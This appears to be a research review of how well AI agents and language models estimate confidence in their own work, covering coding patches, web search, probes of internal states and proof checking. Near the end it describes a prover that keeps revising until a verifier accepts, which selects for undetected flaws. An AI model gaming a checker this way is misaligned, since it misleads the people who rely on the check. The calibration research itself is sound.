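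| Model | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

GPT lowered its estimates for good and bad patches alike. Gemini and Claude correctly lowered theirs more for the bad patches, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

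For GPT, a simple arithmetic correction called Platt scaling worked better than the bug-hunting prompt. It uses forecasts with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. The curve has two adjustable numbers, one that moves all the forecasts up or down and one that spreads them out or squeezes them together. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it cut the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt.

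The corrected forecasts' ECE of 0.01 is less impressive than it sounds. When the original forecasts carry almost no information, the best correction curve moves nearly all of them close to the base rate, here 35%, so the result is little better than a constant forecast. The researchers also probably fitted and scored the curve on the same tasks, since chance alone would typically produce an ECE of about 0.04 or more on 100 new ones. The correction is still useful because it tells users that when GPT forecasts a 73% chance of success, the actual chance is about 35%, and it takes little effort once the outcomes are known.

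Combining estimates did not solve the problem. Taking the lower of the estimates before and after the work reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher one gave GPT its best AUROC in the study, 0.68, but an ECE of 0.44. Agreement between models was also a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right. Before the work, all three models gave the same verdict (above or below 50%) on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

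### What the last step adds

Finished work can be much more informative than it was for these reviewers. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their confidence at every step of long web searches. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. They tested five open-weight models: two versions of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6.

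Halfway through a run, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended with a correct answer. At the end, mean confidence was 65%, still 34 points too high. The agents' ranking of correct runs above incorrect ones improved far more than their calibration. Mean AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete, then reached 0.85 at the last step.

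Li and colleagues attribute this jump mainly to agents changing direction. In one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, although the fourth combined the clues and produced a lead. Its confidence rose to 85% when it opened the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, and to 95% after it confirmed the details. The early estimates applied to searches that the agent then abandoned. At least 87% of the BrowseComp runs contained such a change of direction, and confidence predicted the outcome better after the last change than before it, even among questions of similar difficulty.

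An agent's final confidence can help decide whether to restart a run. Of the runs that ended with confidence below 80%, 95% had failed, but these made up only 46% of all failures. Restarting low-confidence runs produced more correct answers than making agents stop and reflect midway, for a similar number of steps.

An agent searching the web can compare a candidate answer with the clues in the question, whereas the reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro study could only read code. Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in which agents run commands and see the output. The AUROC of the agents' confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. The comparison with the SWE-bench Pro study is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that seeing code run helps an agent judge its work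 more than reading it does. The agents also switched direction less often than on BrowseComp, perhaps because changes to files persist, and this may explain why their confidence became informative earlier than it did there.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A forecaster can get a good AUROC by recognising hard tasks or by recognising runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using benchmarks in which the same agent attempts each task several times. In one example, an agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A forecaster that gives every attempt its task's average success rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but 0.5 among attempts at the same task, because it gives them all the same number.

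Across 80,036 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, a forecaster that knew only how often the same model's other attempts at a task had failed got an AUROC of 0.945. Methods that watched the run in progress got only 0.50 to 0.55 among runs of the same task during the first few turns. In a fixed group of SWE-agent runs, the same-task AUROC of such methods rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

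A forecast's usefulness depends on whether it identifies hard tasks or bad runs. Recognising hard tasks helps an operator decide where to spend money. In a simulation with a budget of two million tokens, an agent solved 162 tasks when it favoured those that needed few tokens and that another model had often solved, and 53 when it took tasks in turn. Stopping bad runs early is harder. In another simulation, early stopping was useful only when the forecast's AUROC within a task was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

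Kaddour and colleagues had one attempt per task from each model, so all their AUROC values compare different tasks. Their checkpoints, such as 25% of a run, also depend on the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends and carries information about the outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor and found that it scored 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of work visible.

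They also tested whether length alone predicts failure. When they compared runs of different tasks, the amount of text so far predicted failure better than the best probe at each of four early checkpoints. Among attempts at the same task, it was no better than guessing (0.50). Length seems to have predicted failure across tasks because hard tasks produce more text. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to forecast their own success, and guards against this confusion by comparing them with a baseline that uses only the step number. Neither result shows whether a longer run also raises an agent's stated confidence.

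### Learning confidence from the record of a run

A researcher can train a separate program to predict success from the record of the run, instead of asking the model how confident it is. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calls this method Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). HTC takes the probability that the model assigned to each token it wrote and condenses these probabilities into 48 features. Some measure how confidence changes from one step to the next, some measure how unsteady it is within a step, and some describe the first and last steps or the length of the run. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each feature and converts the weighted sum into a probability of success. A reduced version drops most of the features.

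Zhang and colleagues tested HTC mainly on question answering and reasoning, with tool-using agents. The table compares the reduced version with the model's stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
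| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, HTC extracted information that the model's stated confidences lacked. On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC improved ECE by a large amount but AUROC only slightly, so most of the ECE improvement came from recalibration. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction applied to the token probabilities, left an ECE of about 0.43 on this benchmark. In its usual form for yes-or-no forecasts, temperature scaling can move a forecast towards 50% but never past it, so it can't turn a high forecast into the low one needed when the model rarely succeeds.

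HTC, a simple regression, needs to learn from runs with known outcomes. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with neural networks on 100 to 400 labelled runs, it was more accurate and more stable. A model that agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time labelled the runs. Hidden tests can supply the labels for code, but when a change is too expensive to test, HTC has to learn from other tasks.

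Its success at this varies widely. The next table gives results for the reduced version, trained either on the benchmark itself or on other benchmarks. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, and GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant.

| Trained on | Used on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on the benchmark itself | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on the benchmark itself |
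|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

In the third row, the transferred program ranked the runs exactly as well as one trained on the exam itself, but its probabilities were off by about 50 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to differences between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. The unchanged AUROC suggests a simpler cause: the program carried over the success rate of a much easier benchmark. If so, about 100 labelled runs would correct most of the error, since that is enough to estimate a success rate to within 10 points.

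The program trained on seven other benchmarks had the lowest ECE of any method on GAIA, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a possible general-purpose layer for agents. But its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%, and worse than the 0.233 of the program trained on GAIA itself.

### Probes of internal states

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares HTC with two kinds of probe on interactive coding tasks. The action probe takes the model's activations at the end of each command, averages them over the run and predicts success from the average. The drift method uses 28 measures of how far the activations move between steps. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

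| Model | Task | Success rate | HTC | Drift | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Bash | 33.5% | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| | SQL | 71.3% | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| | Python | 51.0% | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Bash | 30.3% | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| | SQL | 67.4% | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| | Python | 47.3% | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Bash | 22.5% | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
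| | SQL | 50.0% | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| | Python | 35.6% | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe was best in eight of the nine cases. The exception was on the smallest set, which had 200 Bash tasks, compared with about 1,000 each for SQL and Python. The base-rate trap also appears in the calibration scores. For DeepSeek on Python, a method based on average token probability had the lowest ECE in the study, 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance. The action probe had a higher ECE, 0.040, but a much better Brier score, 0.179 against 0.230.

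Mammen and colleagues tested small models on short tasks of at most ten turns. They trained and tested each probe on separate examples of the same kind of task, so their results don't show whether the probes work on other kinds. They also had only one run per task, so it is unclear how much of the signal reflects task difficulty.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on real codebases from SWE-bench Pro and the older SWE-bench Verified. They ran the tests after each of the 79,480 edits to label whether the code was correct. Their probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. Probes trained on one benchmark and used on the other had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.78 for full and partial correctness, a drop of 0.04 to 0.09. Probes could also predict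 the results of later edits better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead.

Part of this may be easier than judging a patch, because every run starts with code that fails the tests and a probe can gain by telling early steps from late ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether the model's activations in the first ten turns of the Verified runs from this collection could separate successful from failed attempts at the same task. The mean AUROC was about 0.51 for both models. The same activations revealed almost perfectly which project the agent was working on and how long the run had been, both of which help to identify hard tasks. The data rule out an early signal above an AUROC of about 0.55 for Laguna, but not a useful probe of the finished patch, which is what a user deciding whether to accept the patch would need.

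### Newer models and larger changes

The success rates behind these results are already out of date. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved 80% of the tasks and still gave a mean estimate of 73% would be slightly underconfident. The study would have to be repeated on current models to find out whether their stated confidence has risen too. It would be better to use another benchmark, because if about 30% of the tasks in this one are broken, a model that passes 80% of them has passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the total.

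Telling successful runs from failed ones could get harder as models improve. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to detect from the record of a run when the model was stronger. AUROC within a task was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, since the models differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that weak agents show errors and repetition when they fail, while strong agents' failed work looks finished.

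The tests also cover fairly small changes. A patch of 107 lines in four files is much smaller than a change across sixty files, where one wrong assumption can break code the agent never opened. Kaddour and colleagues don't compare small and large patches with similar success rates, so their study can't show whether larger changes increase overconfidence.

### What passing the tests leaves unverified

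All these studies of code count a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares that standard with the judgement of software maintainers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who wrote each patch. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already adopted.

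Some rejections were about style, but others were for patches that didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on their ability. The patches in the sample were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average.

Stricter tests catch some of the faulty patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests never run. It also generates plausible wrong patches that pass the old tests, then writes new tests to reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of the rejected patches may have been valid, because new tests can require details specific to one solution. *SWE-ABS* found this fault in 53 of 500 tasks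 and corrected it before counting.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated about whether its patches will pass the tests and still be overconfident about whether they work. If it gives each patch an 80% chance of passing and 80% do pass, but a fifth of the passing patches are wrong, only 64% of its patches work. Even stricter tests mostly check behaviour, so a patch can pass them and still duplicate logic or waste resources, as *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out. A passing patch can also contain a security hole. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that earlier work on confidence in code had looked only at whether the code functions.

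## Whether longer reasoning and longer inputs raise confidence

When a model changes sixty files or writes a 40-page proof, it reasons for longer, writes a longer answer and usually reads more than when it fixes one function. Any of these could inflate its confidence, and so could the difficulty of the task, which tends to increase with all three.

### Longer reasoning on the same questions

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason before it answered questions about 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. The panel's scientists label such statements with a level of confidence, from low to very high, and the model had to guess the label. Its guesses were 6% too high on average without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens.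 On a second set, of substances and other exposures that a cancer agency had graded by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, the model's overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

Reasoning did little to improve accuracy. On the climate statements, the model got 41.7% of the labels right with no reasoning, 45.0% with a modest budget, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 6 points, so the gain with a modest budget could be due to chance.

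The result shows that some reasoning led the model to overrate how settled the science is. Lacombe and colleagues call this overconfidence, but it is a different error from a model being too confident in its own answers. The model never gave a confidence level for its guesses, and it could have guessed "very high" while being very unsure that the scientists had chosen that label.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for confidence in their own answers to five sets of questions, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The gain was clearest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, accuracy barely rose and ECE got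 worse.

Mei and colleagues also analyzed separately the questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's mean confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

Even a perfectly calibrated model could grow more confident on questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly at low effort, and those 50 plus ten more at high effort. It can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so its confidence in every answer is its overall success rate, which is 50% at low effort and 60% at high effort. Its confidence on the 40 questions it misses both times rises by 10 points, but it is calibrated at both levels. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of overconfidence, because there the error grew over the whole set of questions.

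A model can also show confidence by answering instead of abstaining. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes a test on short factual questions, such as which Texas newspaperman invented "Two-Alarm Chili". At high effort, the model gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions on which it had abstained at low effort. Later training cut this share to 12%. Some of the 41% may be noise, since asking again at low effort would also turn some abstentions into answers. But Reflection found that higher effort led to more wrong answers in general.

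Longer reasoning worsened calibration mostly on questions of factual knowledge. If a model never learned a newspaperman's name, thinking for longer can't supply it, but can produce a plausible guess. On GPQA, where more thinking can lead to the answer, accuracy rose enough to improve calibration.

### Problems with many answers

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on problems with many solutions. The model had to list every timetable that avoids clashes between courses, teachers and rooms, or every subset of a set of numbers that adds up to a target. It then stated its confidence in its list. The researchers compared this confidence with recall, the share of all solutions that the list contained.

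On the timetables, models that reason briefly had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.78 in all three model families. Models that reason at length had an ECE at least 0.18 lower. Among these, OpenAI's o4-mini got below 0.10, but the open models stayed above 0.56.

In two of the three families, however, the comparison was between different models: DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini against o4-mini. The models in each pair differ in training as well as in how long they reason. Only Qwen3-8B was compared with itself, with its thinking mode on and off. Guan and colleagues also report that longer chains of reasoning were associated with lower confidence, but harder problems could cause both the longer reasoning and the lower confidence. In their most convincing test, they stopped the reasoning after a set number of rounds of reflection, and found that more rounds raised recall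 and lowered confidence.

The scoring is also open to question, because confidence in a list could mean confidence that the listed solutions are right or that none are missing. Qwen3-8B's lists for the subset problem were 86% correct but contained only 21% of the solutions. Its ECE against recall was 0.68, which implies a mean confidence of about 90% if its confidence exceeded recall throughout. That would be nearly right if it meant that the listed subsets were correct, but far too high if it meant that the lists were complete. On the timetables, the same calculation gives a confidence of about 87% for lists that were 55% correct, so the model was overconfident there under either meaning.

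| Study | What varied | What counted as confidence | Result of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | Token budget of one model | A guess at how sure scientists are | Guesses rose further above the truth |
| Mei and colleagues | Effort level of two models | Stated confidence in the model's own answer | Better calibration on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA |
| Reflection | Effort level of one model | Answering instead of abstaining | More wrong answers |
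| Guan and colleagues | Mostly the model itself | Confidence in a list, scored against recall | Lower confidence and a smaller error |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. When a model looking for timetables finds another one, this shows that its earlier list was incomplete, which is a good reason to lower its confidence. A model trying to remember a name gets no similar sign that it has missed something.

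### Committing early to an answer

One explanation for the harmful cases is that a model settles on an answer early, writes reasoning that fits it, and then takes the fit as evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a model's first idea is right 60% of the time, and the model then writes ten steps that support it. If it would also have written ten supporting steps for a wrong idea, the steps are no evidence and its confidence should stay at 60%. If it instead treats each step as an independent test that a right idea always passes and a wrong idea passes only 80% of the time, its confidence rises to 93%.

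Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn this explanation into a formal model. In it, a language model first samples a hypothesis, then writes its reasoning one token at a time. The more the text so far supports the hypothesis, the more likely the next token is to support it. Finally, the language model states a confidence that increases with the share of the text that supports the hypothesis. Confidence therefore grows with the length of the reasoning, while the chance of being right stays the same.

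Most of this conclusion follows from the formal model's assumption that reasoning never overturns the hypothesis. The paper also predicts that a little reasoning will improve calibration before more reasoning worsens it. The formal model holds accuracy fixed, so it can produce that early improvement only if confidence starts out too low.

To test the idea, Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four instructions on how much to reason. The mean confidence in the table is the accuracy plus the overconfidence gap they report.

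| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46% | 95% | 49 points | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73% | 98% | 25 points | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65% | 99% | 34 points | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 74% | 98% | 25 points | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. ECE averages the sizes of the errors in each band, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap. With a gap of 25 points, ECE must be at least 0.25, not 0.015. But error was lowest in both columns with the most reasoning, which is the opposite of the predicted drift. Confidence did rise by about three points, as the explanation implies, but it started so close to 100% that it could rise little further.

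The sample is also a problem. The researchers could score both an answer and a confidence in only 42% of the replies, counting those of a larger model that answered without reasoning. If the model hedged more when it was unsure, the discarded replies were the less confident ones. The formal model is a clear statement of the early-commitment explanation, but this experiment gives it almost no support.

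Better evidence comes from *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions. The gpt-oss and Magistral models settled on one option early in their reasoning and then put nearly all the probability on a single answer label, whether or not it was correct. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned at much greater length and weighed several options. Their label probabilities stayed spread out and were calibrated about as well as those of the base models, or better. Here the longer reasoning went with better calibration, which suggests that exploring alternatives matters more than the number of tokens.

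This comparison is only observational, because the model families differ in training. Label probabilities are also hard to interpret as confidence after reasoning. As Michael and colleagues point out, a model that has just written "the answer should be C" will almost certainly choose C next, so the probability partly reflects copying. When Müller and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in words, the gpt-oss models did better than most on the hardest questions, despite their early commitment.

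If models treat fluent reasoning as evidence that an answer is correct, a new instance that reads the reasoning should also become more confident. Mei and colleagues gave a new instance of each model the first instance's reasoning and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. With a neutral prompt, confidence rose. Prompting the new instance to find flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

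Early commitment should matter less when a model regularly receives text that it didn't write. Search results can contradict an agent's first idea when its own reasoning may not. The web-searching agents that Li and colleagues tested were less confident at the end of a run than halfway through, although their records kept growing. They were still far too confident at the end.

### Difficulty without length

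Overconfidence can change a lot even when length stays the same. For a preregistered study of eleven models, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to measure the hard-easy effect. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers know exactly how hard each question is.

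When the guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident by 25 points in the first case and underconfident by 12 in the second. Widening the range raised their confidence by only 46 points, while the actual probability rose by 82.

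This is enough to create a false effect of length. If we draw a straight line through those two results, a model that succeeds on 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones would be about 74% confident on the short tasks and 40% confident on the long ones. It would be 6 points underconfident on short tasks and 20 points overconfident on long ones, even if length had no influence on its confidence.

The effect was much weaker in models trained to reason. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rises as questions get harder, on a scale where 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the models Guan and colleagues compared, scored 0.05 and 0.78 respectively. R1's advantage on the timetables may therefore come from a general sensitivity to difficulty that it learned in training, rather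 than from the length of its reasoning on each problem.

Reasoning models still don't adjust their confidence enough on other tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence clusters on a few high values before training that rewards calibration. Even after that training, mean confidence varies far less between tasks than accuracy does. Such a model will look more overconfident on longer tasks if they are also harder.

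### The probability of a long answer

Confidence calculated by multiplying token probabilities instead falls as an answer gets longer, whether the answer is right or wrong, because no probability can exceed 1.

The product of the token probabilities is the chance of writing exactly those words, not the chance that they are correct. Suppose a model gives a 20-sentence proof a 100% chance of being correct, and each sentence has two equally likely wordings. Any one version of the proof then has a probability of 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

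The product of the token probabilities can also be higher for a wrong short answer than for a correct long one. A wrong answer of 50 tokens at 95% each has a probability of 7.7%, while a correct answer of 500 tokens at 99% each has a probability of 0.7%. Using the geometric mean per token reverses the order, with 95% for the wrong answer and 99% for the correct one.

But averaging token probabilities hides weak points in long answers. Suppose the key claim of a 500-token proof depends on one token that the model chose with a probability of 30%, and every other token had a probability of 99.9%. The average is 99.7%. In a proof ten times as long, it would be almost 99.9%, so the doubtful token would barely lower the average.

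Müller and colleagues tested a method designed to remove the effect of wording. At each token, another model sorts the likely alternatives into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it, and the score counts only the doubt about meaning. The method then multiplies these scores across the answer. The product was still close to zero for all long answers, correct or not, partly because one sorting mistake can ruin it.

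Of the methods compared, only agreement among repeated answers stayed well calibrated, and it did so on questions whose responses averaged more than 2,000 tokens. Because this method compares only final answers, the length of the text before them doesn't matter, but it also can't show that a proof is correct.

Mao and colleagues study how token probabilities change during reasoning. They average the probabilities within each step, then search for rules that separate right answers from wrong ones, such as whether confidence stays above some level between two points. Such a rule can detect a low-confidence step that an overall average would hide. The rules that marked wrong reasoning were similar across tasks, while those for correct reasoning varied more. Finding the rules requires answers that someone has already checked.

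### Confidence and the length of the input

Few studies directly measure how confidence varies with input length. *GreekMMLU* (2026), which tested models on exam questions in Greek, found no meaningful correlation between question length and the confidence of several Llama-based models. Exam questions differ in length by only a few sentences, so this result is weak evidence about how models would treat a 40-page proof.

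Lacombe and colleagues tested a far longer input by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro all 300 climate statements in one prompt. With the four labels scored from 0 to 3, its guesses of the scientists' confidence were too high by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.07 when it saw one statement at a time. Accuracy fell only from 48.7% to 45.3%. But the longer prompt also required 300 answers at once, and the model may have given each statement less thought.

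*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) is a better-controlled test of long inputs, which placed long passages of Shakespeare before unrelated problems. With the passages added, all five models reasoned less and answered fewer of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems correctly.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
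|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The passage didn't seem to confuse the models. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model wrote that the passage was irrelevant and continued. On easier problems, it took nearly as long as usual to reach a first answer, and most of the reasoning it skipped was from the stage after that, when a model normally double-checks.

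To test whether the extra text itself discourages checking, the researchers took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It also wrote "wait" half as often with the irrelevant text. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference came from the prompt.

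A model that stops checking sooner acts as if it were surer of its answer, but it may not state a higher probability. These results are therefore only indirect evidence that a longer input raises confidence. Shakespeare is also very different from a long proof or codebase, which the model has to use and whose length may also affect how accurately it checks.

### How to separate length from difficulty

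Researchers could compare a model's overconfidence on long and short tasks that it solves equally often. For example, they could run the model several times on a large set of theorems, then pick long and short ones with the same success rate.

Choosing the tasks this way can make the model look overconfident. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of success per attempt on nine in ten of the long theorems, and a 50% chance on the rest. Among those it solves in exactly two of four attempts, the average chance of success is only about 28%, because many are theorems with a 10% chance on which the model got lucky. If the short theorems really have a 50% success rate, the long group is still harder. The researchers would need fresh attempts to check that the two groups are equally hard. They would also need about 400 tasks of each length to reliably detect a 10-point difference in overconfidence,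 because a single success or failure is weak evidence of the underlying chance.

LifeEval allows an easier test because its true probabilities are already known. Researchers could place 0, 1,000 or 16,000 tokens of unrelated text before each question and keep the four margins of error from 1 to 20 years. If length inflates confidence, the gap between stated confidence and true probability should grow with the added text at every margin. If only difficulty matters, the added text should make no difference. Even if the extra text led to worse guesses, the life tables would still give the right probability for each one. Because long inputs shorten reasoning, the researchers would have to vary the reasoning budget separately.

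Researchers could write two versions of the same proof, one concise and one with routine steps spelled out and a few correct but unnecessary lemmas added. Since either both versions are valid or neither is, any difference in confidence between them is a difference in the overconfidence gap, even if nobody has checked the proof. If the difference in confidence between versions typically varies by 15 points from proof to proof, about 20 proofs would be enough to detect an average shift of 10 points.

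If padding were added to an input, a fall in the model's confidence would be harder to interpret than a rise. A model with a fixed budget can check a smaller share of the longer version, which is a legitimate reason for lower confidence. But padding adds no evidence, so a rise would mean that length alone is increasing the model's confidence.

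## Language models as checkers of long proofs

A user with a 40-page proof and no expert available can ask a language model to read the proof and accept or reject it. The probability that an accepted proof is correct depends on how often the checker accepts flawed proofs (its false acceptance rate), how often it rejects correct ones (its false rejection rate), and what fraction of the proofs it receives are correct.

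### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose 20% of proofs are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts 190 of the 200 correct ones and 320 of the 800 flawed ones. So only 190 of the 510 accepted proofs, or about 37%, are correct.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A rejection is far more informative, because only 10 of the 490 rejected proofs (2%) are correct.

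Reducing false rejections would hardly make an accepted proof more likely to be correct. If the checker accepted every correct proof, 38% of accepted proofs would be correct instead of 37%. Halving the false acceptance rate to 20% would raise that share from 37% to 54%. For 95% of accepted proofs to be correct, the checker could accept only about one in 80 flawed proofs.

The base rate matters just as much. If 80% of proofs are correct, as they might be for textbook exercises, an accepted proof is correct 90% of the time. If only 1% are correct, as they might be for famous open problems, the figure is 2.3%.

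### Why a second reading adds so little

If a second checker whose mistakes are independent of the first's also accepts the proof, the odds rise by another factor of 2.4, and the probability reaches 59%. A second reading by the same model raises the probability less, because the model tends to miss the same flaw twice.

Suppose a model always accepts a third of flawed proofs because it cannot detect their flaws, and accepts each of the others with 10% probability per check. It then accepts 40% of flawed proofs on one check (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.4) and 34% on two checks in a row. Two independent checkers with the same 40% rate would both accept only 16%.

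| Acceptances in a row | Independent checkers: proofs accepted | Of those, correct | Same model: proofs accepted | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 37% | 51% | 37% |
| Two | 31% | 59% | 45% | 40% |
| Three | 22% | 77% | 44% | 39% |

A third reading by the same model isn't worthwhile. By then, nearly all the remaining flawed proofs have flaws the model can't detect, so it passes them again, and it has another 5% chance of rejecting each correct proof.

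Three independent checkers raise the share of accepted proofs that are correct to 77%, but they also reject 14% of the correct proofs. Similarly, a prover and a verifier that discuss a proof and answer only when they agree are right more often but answer fewer questions. The discussion can also backfire if the prover keeps revising until the verifier accepts, because that selects for flaws the verifier can't detect. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) mentions a known failure of this kind, the "cognitive well", in which a grader overlooks the same basic mistake in a whole family of candidate proofs.

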